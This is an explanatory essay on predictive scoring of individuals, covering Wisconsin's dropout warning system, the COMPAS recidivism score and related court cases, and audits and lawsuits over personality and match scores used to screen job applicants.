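Sivak and colleagues also estimated how well any model could do by simulating the chance involved in conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure. They found a ceiling between 0.86 and 0.96, depending on the data and on how many births they attributed to failed contraception. The best models score well below it, so there may be room to improve. Cantrell and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown how well the newest methods would predict the Fragile Families outcomes.

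For now, a register model of this quality is wrong about nearly half of the people it predicts will have a child, and it misses more than a third of those who do. An agency could still use such forecasts to estimate how many school places a city will need, because individual errors partly cancel out in a total. But when the agency makes a decision about one person, there are no other errors to offset a wrong forecast.

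### Wisconsin's dropout score

Schools already use predictions of this kind. In 2011 Wisconsin's education department asked for $20 million to send directly to struggling districts. The governor instead cut state school funding by nearly $800 million and dropped the grant programme. According to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), the department then looked for a technical solution, and in 2012 it began piloting the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS).

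DEWS scored every pupil in grades 6 to 9 on how likely they were to finish high school on time. It used more than 40 features, including test scores, attendance, disciplinary record, race, gender and family income, along with facts about the school such as its size. The department retrained the models each year on earlier cohorts whose results it already knew. Schools saw each pupil's name labelled green for low risk, yellow for moderate or red for high.

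The threshold was a 78.5% chance of graduating on time, with a margin of about 3 points either way. Pupils got a red label if their score plus the margin was below the threshold, and a green label if their score minus the margin was above it.

For *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), Perdomo, Britton and colleagues obtained the scores and later graduation records of about 215,000 pupils. They found that the labels separated pupils into groups with very different prospects. The last column of the table is calculated from their percentages.

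| Label | Share of pupils | Graduated on time | Did not graduate on time, per 1,000 pupils scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 83% | 97% | about 25 |
| Moderate risk | 6% | 83% | about 10 |
| High risk | 11% | just under 70% | about 33 |

The score's AUC was 0.80, where 0.5 is chance. Perdomo and colleagues conclude that DEWS sorted pupils accurately, and contrast this with the poor results for other life outcomes. The contrast is smaller than it looks, because a score can separate groups well and still leave most of the variation between individuals unexplained. Predicting each pupil's graduation from the label alone, using the rates in the table, gives an R² of only about 0.12, between the best scores for eviction and for grades in the Challenge.

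The Markup reported that when DEWS gave pupils a red label, predicting that they would not graduate on time, it was wrong nearly three quarters of the time. Its designers accepted more false alarms to miss fewer dropouts, as the reporter explained in PBS Wisconsin's *Todd Feathers on the Wisconsin Dropout Early Warning System*. That is reasonable if the label leads to tutoring. In Racine, though, middle schools once used the scores to choose pupils for a "Violence Free Zone" programme, which included sending disruptive pupils to a separate classroom.

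The false alarm rate was also 42 percentage points higher for Black pupils than for white pupils, and 18 points higher for Hispanic pupils, according to Privacy International's *Wisconsin schools use early warning system to identify potential dropouts*. The article credits these figures to the Berkeley researchers, but they come from the state's own analysis in 2021.

Perdomo's team found a seemingly opposite pattern, in which white pupils scored about 0.35 and non-white pupils about 0.6 when both groups' actual graduation rate was 80%. A school starting with the lowest scores would therefore have reached the white pupils first, although both groups were equally likely to drop out.

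The two findings are compatible if the false alarm rate is the false positive rate, meaning the share of eventual graduates who got a warning. Non-white pupils in Wisconsin graduate less often and so tend to get lower scores, which means a larger share of those who do graduate fall below the threshold. The model also overestimated the risk for all pupils, most of all for white pupils.

### Whether the label helped anyone

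To measure the effect of the labels, the researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compares pupils just on either side of a threshold. Pupils who narrowly get a red label are nearly the same in every other respect as those who narrowly get a yellow one, so a jump in graduation rates at the threshold can be attributed to the label and whatever the school did in response. The researchers included only districts whose staff had logged on to see the scores.

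Moving from yellow to red raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.0 to 11.6. The estimate for moving from green to yellow was 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1. The Markup, which saw the results before publication, reported that DEWS had no effect. The paper's conclusion is more cautious, because the data are consistent with no benefit or a large one, and the comparison covers only pupils close to a threshold, not those at greatest risk.

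The label's effects are also hard to determine. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the department recommended that schools attend to high-risk pupils first but did not prescribe what to do for them, and that nobody systematically recorded what schools did. If graduation rates did not rise, the help may have failed, or pupils may never have received any.

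Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools needed individual scores. They trained two new models on data from about 160,000 pupils. One used everything on file, and the other used only facts about the school and district, so it gave the same score to everyone in the same environment. They tested both on 40,000 other pupils and looked at the 11% of pupils each model scored lowest. In the full model's group, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% in the environment-only model's group.

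They argue that this difference hardly matters. If a form of help adds 5 percentage points to the chance of graduating for a pupil at 61%, it adds as much for a pupil at 68%, because neither is close to 100%. Schools could therefore have chosen whom to help by environment and had the same effect on the state's graduation rate, which would have been cheaper and would not have required labelling any child.

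The argument assumes that help works equally well for both groups. If it works better for pupils at greater risk, the individual score has an advantage, because about 39 of every 100 pupils it selects would otherwise fail to graduate on time, compared with 32 of every 100 selected by the simpler method. The data show no clear sign of such differences, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule them out. Choosing by environment also misses struggling pupils in good schools. The researchers accept this drawback because such schools have fewer pupils at risk and more staff time for each. They also warn that the result may not hold in places less segregated than Wisconsin.

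Their argument is strongest for the schools where dropouts are most concentrated. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools, which the state could identify without a model, account for 10% of all its dropouts, and over 90% of the students in those five qualify for free or reduced-price lunches.

### What pupils and schools knew

The pupils The Markup interviewed were surprised to learn that DEWS existed. The department's guide for schools did not mention that race, gender and eligibility for subsidised lunches were among the inputs. "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out,'" one superintendent said. Staff in another district had called the scores an exciting resource, but its superintendent changed her mind after reading the findings.

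A spokesperson for the department denied that the system was racist and called it "math that reflects our systems". That is a fair description of the model, which reproduced patterns in past graduation rates, but it does not explain why a school should hold those patterns against a particular child. A pupil could not change her race or her family's income, or contest a label that nobody had told her about. Even if she had known, she could have disproved the label only by graduating several years later.

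A former pupil of Milwaukee's north side schools wrote in The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023) that the state should use such data "to figure out ways to improve the environment" in higher-risk areas. Perdomo and colleagues came to much the same conclusion from the graduation records.

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023. In a letter, it told districts that it was pausing the system to explore tools that would meet the current needs of staff and pupils. On its *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* page, it advised them to rely on local data in the meantime.

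A more accurate model would not have settled whether DEWS was worth having, because there was no evidence that schools could use its warnings to help pupils graduate. A tutoring programme that worked would not have made the label correct for the seven in ten red-labelled pupils who graduated anyway. An institution that judges a child by a forecast has to show that the forecast is reliable for individuals, and one that uses a forecast to distribute help has to show that the help works.

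## COMPAS and the prisoner who could not correct his score

Wisconsin's education department meant its red label to bring pupils extra help. American courts and parole boards use similar forecasts when they decide who goes to prison and who stays there, so a wrong forecast can deprive someone of their freedom. The best known is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which Northpointe, now Equivant, developed in 1998. Officials had used it to assess more than a million people by early 2018, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018).

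### What the score predicts

An assessment starts with 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records, according to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*. Many are about the person's own record. Others, according to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, are about whether a parent ever went to jail or how many friends take illegal drugs. The answers are used to calculate scores on 22 scales, and officials receive a report on both risk and needs such as housing. Each risk score runs from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labelled low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The scores rank a person against a comparison group, so an 8 does not mean an 80% chance of a new offence.

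Broward County in Florida uses COMPAS scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Wisconsin's corrections department adopted COMPAS statewide in 2012 to plan supervision and treatment, and judges then saw the scores in the reports they read before sentencing. New York's parole board consults a version designed for prisoners approaching release.

The construct in all these settings is reoffending, but the target is a new arrest. In a 2009 study of its own tool, Northpointe counted arrests that led to fingerprinting, a charge and a court filing. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, notes that American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the latest figures at the time. A burglar whom nobody catches therefore counts as not reoffending, and an innocent person whom the police arrest and charge counts as a reoffender. If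 the police catch offenders in one group more often than in another, the data will misstate the difference in reoffending between the groups. Coston cites research suggesting that the relationship between arrests and offending differs by race. Unlike the hospital, which had blood tests, a court has no better record to check the target against.

### The dispute over racial bias

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation that made COMPAS famous. Its reporters obtained the scores of everyone Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014 and matched them to later criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the results for 7,214 defendants with two years of follow-up, treating a medium or high score as a flag. The table shows the rates for the two largest groups. The first and last rows are calculated from ProPublica's counts.

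| | Black defendants (3,696) | White defendants (2,454) |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| False discovery rate | 37% | 41% |

Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among people who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low score. ProPublica concluded that the software was biased against Black defendants.

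Northpointe (now Equivant) analysed the same data and rejected this conclusion. Its *Response to ProPublica* objects that the reporters chose statistics that ignore the two groups' different base rates. The company argued that a fair score should mean the same thing for everyone, and COMPAS did fairly well on that measure. About six in ten flagged people in each group were arrested again, and the flags were wrong slightly more often for white defendants.

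ProPublica based its case mainly on the false positive rate, which matters to a defendant who will not reoffend, while Northpointe used the false discovery rate, which matters more to a judge who has only the score.

### Why the measures conflict

Could a better score satisfy both sides? Chouldechova showed that it generally could not. The formula that links the false discovery rate (FDR) to the base rate p can be solved for the false positive rate (FPR). With FNR for the false negative rate, it becomes

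FPR = p / (1 − p) · FDR / (1 − FDR) · (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same false discovery rate and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The invented example below uses base rates close to those in Broward County.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| New arrest | 500 | 400 |
| Flagged, new arrest | 300 | 240 |
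| Flagged, no new arrest | 200 | 160 |
| False discovery rate | 200 of 500 = 40% | 160 of 400 = 40% |
| False negative rate | 200 of 500 = 40% | 160 of 400 = 40% |
| False positive rate | 200 of 500 = 40% | 160 of 600 = 27% |

To bring group A's false positive rate down to 27%, the score could wrongly flag only 133 of its members. If 40% of flags must still be wrong, it could correctly flag only 200 people and would miss 300 of the 500 with a new arrest. If it somehow kept all 300 correct flags, 31% of flags would be wrong in group A and 40% in group B, which is the kind of inequality Northpointe objected to. Using the real data, Chouldechova calculated that matching the false positive rates without changing the share of flags that are wrong would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants from 28% to around 70%.

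*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores without a threshold. The first fairness condition it considered is that a given score should correspond to the same probability of reoffending in each group. The other two are that people who will reoffend should have the same average score in each group, and so should people who will not. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups reoffend at the same rate, and they can hold approximately only if one of these is nearly true. The theorem covers any method of assigning risk, so a judge who estimated risk by instinct would face the same conflict.

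Which measure matters more depends on what the institution does with the score. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives flagged people the longest permitted sentence and everyone else the shortest. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference between the two groups' average sentences is the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the gap between the longest and shortest sentences. If those sentences are a year apart, Broward County's rates imply that Black defendants who would have had no new arrest get sentences about two and a half months longer, on average, than their white counterparts. If a flag brought only an offer of drug treatment, the same inequality would do much less harm.

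The theorems show that some imbalance was unavoidable, but they don't show that the base rates measure behaviour fairly, because these are rates of arrest. Differences in age and criminal record also don't explain the whole gap. Chouldechova found that among people with no new arrest, the odds of a medium or high score were still 1.7 times as high for Black defendants after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

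*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in how ProPublica built its dataset inflated the two-year re-arrest rate, which was 45.1% in its data and 36.2% after correction. The correction barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds, but it shows that the flags were less reliable than they had appeared. If the error rates stay as they were, the formula implies that about 48% of all flagged defendants had no new arrest, compared with 39% in ProPublica's table.

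COMPAS also failed to meet Northpointe's preferred standard when men and women in Broward County were compared. Among people with high scores, 61.2% of men were arrested again within two years, compared with 47.5% of women. Northpointe sells a separate version for women, which the county did not use.

### Untrained people and a two-variable model

Those arguing over fairness assumed that COMPAS predicted well enough to be worth using. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College tested this by comparing COMPAS with people who had no training in criminal justice. They recruited 400 participants online and showed each one 50 short descriptions of real Broward County defendants, giving the person's sex, age, current charge, and numbers of adult and juvenile offences. The participants guessed whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years, and after each answer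 they learned whether they were right. They were right 62% of the time, and COMPAS was right 65% of the time. Since about 48% of the defendants in this dataset had a new arrest, someone who always answered "no" would have been right about 52% of the time.

Dressel and Farid also fitted simple statistical models. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*, a model with seven variables was right 66.6% of the time, and one with only age and number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS and had about the same racial disparities.

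In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) suspected that the experiment had made the task unusually easy for people. Judges read long files full of irrelevant detail and seldom find out what happened to the people they released. The team repeated the study with 645 participants and changed how much detail and feedback they received. The table shows how often the predictions for Broward County defendants were right. The last column is for a simple model that the researchers fitted to the same few facts the participants saw.

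| Prediction | People, with feedback | People, without feedback | COMPAS | Simple model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest (base rate 48%) | 64% | 62% | 65% | 68% |
| New arrest for violence (base rate 11%) | 83% | 60% | 89% | 89% |

The first row reproduces Dressel and Farid's result. In the second row people did much worse, because they kept overestimating the risk even though the researchers had told them the base rate. The software's 89% is no better than the result of predicting that nobody would have a new arrest for violence.

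Better evidence for the algorithms comes from how well they ranked people by risk. The researchers used records from a rival tool, the LSI-R, and gave participants ten more facts about each person, such as employment and drinking. In one set of records, the half of the cases that participants considered riskiest contained 58% of those who later returned to prison, compared with about 50% in a random half. The LSI-R's riskiest half contained 74%, and the riskiest half according to the researchers' own model contained 80%. When participants had only the five basic facts, they had generally done about as well as the algorithms.

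The participants were online volunteers, so neither experiment measured how judges decide real cases. But judges work in conditions closer to those in which the volunteers did badly, so the study is a reasonable argument for using statistics. It is a weaker argument for COMPAS, because a simple model that anyone could publish did at least as well in every comparison reported here. Courts therefore do not seem to gain accuracy by accepting a secret formula.

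### Question 19

Glenn Rodríguez was sixteen when police arrested him for his part in an armed robbery that left a car dealership employee dead. Twenty-six years later, he had taken college classes in prison, trained service dogs for wounded veterans, and gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction. He had a job and a place to live lined up. In July 2016, New York's parole board refused to release him, citing his "high COMPAS risk score for prison misconduct".

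Rebecca Wexler, a lawyer at the Legal Aid Society in New York City, told Rodríguez's story in *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017). New York's version of COMPAS assesses prison misconduct partly from the prison's records of rule-breaking and partly from question 19, in which an evaluator judges whether the prisoner seems to have "notable disciplinary issues". Rodríguez's evaluator ticked "yes".

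Rodríguez could see that answer, and his record contradicted it. But Northpointe kept the weights secret, so nobody at the prison could say how much the answer had affected his score. To find out, he asked other prisoners to show him their assessments. One man's answers matched his own except on question 19. When another man who also had a "yes" was reassessed, only that answer changed, and his score fell from 8 to 1.

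He sent a written complaint to a supervisor. In September the official who ran such assessments agreed in a letter that the answer should change. The letter also said that the board should not see the original at his next hearing, but no new assessment followed. Rodríguez wrote to lawyers and filed a formal grievance, but in January 2017 he went before the board with the same score. This time the commissioners talked about how young he had been and granted parole. He left prison in mid-May.

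Wexler's two accounts differ on whether the prisoner could show how the error affected his score. In The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), she wrote that he could not explain the effect without the weights. Her longer magazine article shows that he found strong evidence of it in other men's scores. He could not rescore his own answers with question 19 corrected, and the officials who could have done so did not. Most prisoners would not have found such evidence, since few know enough people with nearly identical answers.

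His case was also easier than most, because his complaint concerned something that had already happened, and the prison's own files could settle it. A prisoner with a high score for re-arrest would be in a worse position. Even if officials corrected every answer, he could not prove that he would stay out of trouble while the board kept him in prison. The published error rates would not help him either. They come from people who were free long enough for a new arrest to be possible, so nobody can count the false positives among those who stayed in prison. After a denial, he may also have to wait up to 15 years for his next hearing in some states, Wang (2025) reports in *Parole in Perspective*.

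### State v. Loomis

Eric Loomis's case brought the same question of secrecy to the courts. Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, said that he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high on all three of its risk scores. The report containing the scores included a warning that they were not intended to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor still urged the judge to use them in sentencing, and the judge mentioned them when he ruled out probation. The judge sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

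Loomis argued that this violated his constitutional right to due process because the secret formula kept him from checking the score's accuracy, the score was based on data about groups when he was entitled to an individual sentence, and it took his sex into account. In July 2016, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments and upheld the sentence (*State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, 2016).

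On secrecy, the court noted that he could check the 21 questions and answers listed in his report, such as his 12 previous arrests, and could argue that other information showed the score was wrong. Rodríguez's experience shows that checking the answers may help little, because a prisoner can find a wrong one and still not know whether it changed his score by seven points or not at all.

The second remedy conflicts with the court's account of the score. The judges accepted that COMPAS can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk person. Wisconsin's corrections department acknowledged, for example, that someone young and unemployed with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision will score medium or high for violence, even if he has never been violent. If the score describes only people with similar records, Loomis cannot use facts about himself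 to prove it wrong. He can only use them to persuade a judge to ignore it, and the court said it expected judges to use their discretion in this way.

The court reasoned that men have higher re-arrest rates than women, so a score that ignored sex would misclassify both. The figures for women in Broward County support this reasoning about accuracy. Whether a court may treat a man more severely because of other men's behaviour is a separate question, and the court did not rule on equal protection because Loomis had not raised it.

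The ruling did limit how judges may use the score. Judges may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can safely stay in the community. They must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports must also warn that the formula is secret, that some studies have found racial disparities, and that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population, four years after the state adopted it.

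These limits are hard to enforce. The sentencing judge said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and the court concluded that he had given it "little or no weight". A defendant has no obvious way to test the judge's claim.

The justices themselves had trouble understanding COMPAS. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers, yet had turned down Northpointe's request to file a brief explaining it. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. She agreed with the result but would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. The United States Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 26 June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, so the question remains open outside Wisconsin.

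Wexler's simpler remedy is to let the defence examine the formula under a court order that forbids sharing it. Courts already do this in commercial disputes, and one maker of DNA-analysis software gives defendants access to its code on such terms. This would have allowed someone to recalculate Rodríguez's score.

### Parole scores since Loomis

New York's parole board was still using COMPAS in May 2023, when the law professor Martha Rayner criticised its secrecy in a *Times Union* opinion article reported by Fordham Law News (2023). *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* (Heller, Green and colleagues, 2021) reviewed transcripts of New York parole interviews and found that commissioners also turned down people with low risk scores. The original crime was at least part of the reason for denial in 90% of the sampled interviews. A corrected score might therefore not have freed Rodríguez in 2016, and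 he was released in 2017 with the score uncorrected.

Louisiana has since given a risk score far more power than Wisconsin's court would allow. ProPublica's *An algorithm deemed this nearly blind 70-year-old prisoner a ‘moderate risk.’* (2025) describes a state law that bars prisoners from going before the parole board unless a tool called TIGER rates them as low risk, which rules out early release for thousands of people. Civil rights lawyers say the law may be unconstitutional and could disproportionately harm Black prisoners.

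The prisoner in the headline is Calvin Alexander, who had taken anger management classes, learned a trade, enrolled in drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record. ProPublica reports that TIGER does not count such efforts because it relies on facts about a person that cannot change. Knowing the exact formula would not help him much, because if those facts are correct, he has no error to point out and nothing he does in prison will improve his score.

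## Personality scores and match scores for job applicants

Nothing a Louisiana prisoner does can improve his TIGER score, whereas some job applicants' scores can change when they save the same résumé as a different type of file. Rhea, Markey and colleagues found this when they tested Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that infer personality from résumés and online profiles (*An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, 2022).

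### What the vendors claimed

Both products score a person on dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness, the four traits of a commercial personality test called DiSC. Humantic also scores the "Big Five" traits, such as extraversion, which have more support in academic psychology. An employer describes an ideal candidate, for instance by entering the LinkedIn address of a current employee, and the software rates how closely each applicant matches. The recruiter decides how to use the results, and might interview everyone whose match exceeds 90%, or read only the 25 résumés with the highest steadiness scores.

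Humantic listed Apple, PayPal and McKinsey among its users, and Crystal claimed 90% of the Fortune 500 as users, but neither distinguished hiring from other uses such as sales. Humantic claimed 80 to 100% accuracy and Crystal claimed 80%, but neither explained much about how it measured this. The company behind DiSC advises against using the test to screen applicants.

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether personality tests predict job performance. Rhea and colleagues set that question aside and tested whether the products met their vendors' own assumptions. Both vendors let an employer rank an applicant scored from a résumé against one scored from a LinkedIn profile, and compare scores produced months apart. These comparisons make sense only if a person would get much the same score from either source and at either time.

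### Changing one thing at a time

The team recruited 94 graduate students in technical subjects at New York University, of whom 89 supplied résumés and 92 supplied LinkedIn profiles. It prepared several versions of each résumé, changing the file type in one and adding a LinkedIn address in another, and tested them using ordinary subscriptions that cost about $3,000 in total. The tests lasted from November 2020 to September 2021. After a week, Humantic noticed and offered to collaborate. The researchers declined to stay independent, and so gave up any chance of seeing how the model worked internally.

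For each trait, they ranked the participants by their scores on two versions and calculated the rank correlation between the two orders. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and a negative value means the orders tend to run in opposite directions. They required at least 0.90, which a standard textbook on psychological measurement describes as the bare minimum for decisions about individuals, with 0.95 as preferable.

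| Product and comparison | Least stable trait | Most stable trait |
|---|---|---|
| Crystal, same résumé as PDF and as plain text | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Crystal, résumé and LinkedIn profile | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Crystal, LinkedIn profile 8 to 10 months apart | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Humantic, same résumé as PDF and as Word file | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Humantic, same résumé 31 days apart | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Humantic, résumé with and without a LinkedIn address | 0.08 | 0.69 |
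| Humantic, LinkedIn profile 7 to 9 months apart | 0.23 | 0.77 |

Crystal's steadiness scores fell into clusters, and nobody scored between 40 and 50. A small change in the input could therefore change a person's score by a large amount. Two participants scored about 30 with a plain-text résumé and about 60 with a PDF, while two others dropped by the same amount. If a recruiter had read only the 25 résumés with the highest steadiness scores, file type might have determined which of these people were included.

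Crystal's median steadiness score was 22 or 23 in every test, because the people whose scores rose roughly balanced those whose scores fell. An employer that checked only the overall distribution would have thought the product was stable.

Crystal scored the résumés and LinkedIn profiles on the same day, within two weeks of receiving the résumés, so the source is the only plausible explanation for the difference. Humantic scored the résumés with and without a LinkedIn address about four months apart, and participants may have edited their profiles in between. But its scores for an unchanged résumé barely moved in a month, so the delay alone is unlikely to explain a correlation of 0.08 between the two sets of scores. The drift in LinkedIn scores over most of a year may also reflect real edits, but a profile can change much faster than a personality. Employers who compare new scores with old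 ones on file would therefore be comparing profiles rather than personalities.

### Why an unreliable score cannot be valid

Reliability limits validity, and a simple model of measurement shows by how much. Suppose that each score is the sum of a person's true level of a trait, T, and an error, and that the errors in two scores X₁ and X₂ are unrelated to T and to each other. Then

corr(X₁, X₂) = corr(X₁, T) · corr(X₂, T)

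Crystal's two dominance scores, one from the résumé and one from LinkedIn, correlated at 0.23. If both measured dominance equally well, each would correlate with it at about 0.48 (the square root of 0.23, which is only an approximation for rank correlations), and real differences in dominance would explain only 23% of the variation in the scores. One score may have been better, but only if the other was worse. If the résumé score had been perfect, the LinkedIn score would have correlated with dominance at 0.23. Employers could not tell which score to trust, and Crystal let them use the two interchangeably.

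A reliable score can still be invalid, so the audit could not have shown that the products measure personality. It also did not measure how much harm the scores did. The researchers did not test the match scores because they did not know how employers describe their ideal candidates or what thresholds employers set. They also left out the written personality descriptions that come with the numbers, and they had no data on who got interviews. The audit did not establish whether the products discriminate. The participants were technical students, mostly in their twenties, and other applicants' scores might have been more or less stable. The vendors may also have changed their software since 2021.

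### What applicants could not control

Humantic's scores were unstable because, when a résumé contained both an email address and a LinkedIn address, the software permanently linked the two and took information from LinkedIn. The researchers confirmed this with their own accounts. They submitted résumés that were blank except for an email address, and Humantic returned profiles with names, photographs and job histories.

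Humantic linked one participant's LinkedIn profile to the email address of a referee whose contact details the participant had listed. If the referee later applied for a job, the software could have scored him on the participant's career. The score for a LinkedIn profile also changed after the researchers submitted a linked résumé containing words such as "sneaky" and "adversarial", so a stranger who knew an applicant's email address might have been able to alter her score.

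Humantic's website offered a way to opt out, but it seemed not to work. After the researchers entered participants' details there, the old scores stayed on the dashboard, and submitting the same details from a new account produced new scores. Humantic also produced profiles from LinkedIn accounts that their owners had deactivated. Rhea and colleagues thought this might breach Californians' legal right to have companies delete their data.

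An applicant whose steadiness score halved because of her résumé's file type would have found no false statement in the résumé to correct. She probably would not have known about the score. The students saw their profiles only because the researchers offered the profiles in return for taking part.

### Eightfold's match score

A lawsuit in California concerns whether American law already entitles applicants to know about such scores. On 20 January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, whose software ranks applicants for employers such as Microsoft, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (Sagafi, Aaronson and colleagues, 2026) sets out their case.

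Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied to PayPal for two senior product manager jobs, through a web address that included "eightfold.ai/careers". She did not get an interview. The complaint can only allege that Eightfold scored her, and she does not know what the score was or whether it affected the outcome.

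Eightfold's match score runs from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.5. According to the complaint, which draws on Eightfold's own publications, a language model first compares the applicant's résumé with the job description. The software then calculates features such as how far the applicant's skills overlap with those in the job description, whether the job is a natural next step in her career, and how closely she resembles the hiring manager and the employees who do the job well. A model trained on tens of millions of past applications with known outcomes combines these features into a score, and the employer sees a ranked list. The company's privacy policy also describes drawing inferences about applicants' attitudes, intelligence and aptitudes.

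Vendors have a serious argument for this kind of scoring, since large employers get more applications than recruiters can read with care. Eightfold says its software can recognise that a machine learning engineer at a financial technology company and a data scientist at an insurer have similar abilities, whereas a recruiter skimming for a familiar job title might reject one of them. It also says its scoring beats general-purpose language models because it learns from real résumés, job descriptions and hiring outcomes. Lin and colleagues' experiments on reoffending give the general argument some support, because statistical models ranked people better than volunteers did.

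Those experiments, however, counted returns to prison after the assessment. Eightfold's outcomes include who got an interview, an offer or a job, which are employers' decisions and may not reflect how well people went on to work. A model that predicts such decisions accurately can reproduce past recruiters' prejudices, as the admissions algorithm at St George's Medical School did. The argument for scoring also assumes that software is more consistent than people, but the audit of Humantic and Crystal shows that it may not be. An applicant rejected by a careless recruiter can apply elsewhere, but Eightfold has more than 100 customers, so its errors can affect the same applicant at several employers. Eightfold does fit the score to each job, so a low score for one need not mean a low score for the next.

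### What the Fair Credit Reporting Act would give applicants

Congress wrote the Fair Credit Reporting Act, known mainly as the law on credit bureaus, with employment in mind too. When Senator William Proxmire introduced the bill in 1969, he described a company with files on 45 million people. The files covered their drinking, marital quarrels and adultery, and came largely from conversations with neighbours.

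The Act therefore defines a "consumer report" broadly, as a communication about someone's creditworthiness, character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life that is used to help decide whether they get credit, insurance or a job. The report must come from a "consumer reporting agency", meaning anyone who, for a fee, regularly assembles or evaluates information about consumers to supply such reports to third parties.

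If a match score is a consumer report, applicants gain several rights. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* lists the employer's duties, and the complaint adds those of the agency:

- Before obtaining the report, the employer must tell the applicant in a separate document and get her written permission.
- Before rejecting her because of it, the employer must give her a copy and a summary of her rights.
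- If she asks, the agency must show her the information it holds and its sources.
- If she disputes something as inaccurate or incomplete, the agency must investigate, correct it where appropriate and notify the employer.

The agency must also follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible. According to National Law Review, the plaintiffs only have to show that Eightfold compiled reports without following these rules, not that the score is biased or wrong. Damages are $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation.

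Eightfold denies that it belongs in this category. It says that it uses data that candidates share or its customers provide. According to HR Brew's *AI-powered hiring platform Eightfold AI faces lawsuit over hiring data* (2026), it also says that candidates can view and correct errors. The company had the case moved to federal court in San Francisco, and in April 2026 it asked the judge to dismiss it. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports its argument that it makes software which employers build into their own systems for internal use, which would make it more like a spreadsheet maker than a credit bureau. An opinion article, TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026), also opposes treating software vendors as reporting agencies.

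Whether Eightfold counts as a reporting agency depends heavily on where its data come from. The complaint cites the company's privacy policy as evidence that it builds profiles from LinkedIn, GitHub and other outside sites, and alleges that it keeps applicants' data to evaluate them and others for later jobs, neither of which a spreadsheet maker does. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that administers the Act, said that a company could count as a reporting agency if it scored workers using data from sources other than the employer receiving the score. That guidance fits the plaintiffs' case well, but the bureau withdrew it in May 2025, as FindLaw notes, so they must rely mainly on the statute itself. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still treated the question as open on 1 October 2026.

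### What disputing a score could mean

Suppose the plaintiffs win and an applicant receives a copy of her report with a match score of 2. She might find that a job is missing, or that the software has confused her with someone who has the same name. When Rhea's team gave Humantic the Twitter account of a famous pop star, Humantic linked the singer to a software engineer with the same name. The Act works well for errors like these, because the applicant can prove them with documents and the agency must correct them.

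Inferred characteristics are hard to dispute. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) mentions labels such as "team player" and "introvert". An applicant could offer a reference or a questionnaire in reply, but neither would settle the matter, since there is no agreed record of who is an introvert. A match score predicts how well she would do in the job, and if she is rejected, she has no performance in that job to test the prediction against. A prisoner has the same problem when a parole board refuses to release him because of a high risk score.

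If every fact in the file is right, the agency could also investigate her complaint and leave her score at 2.

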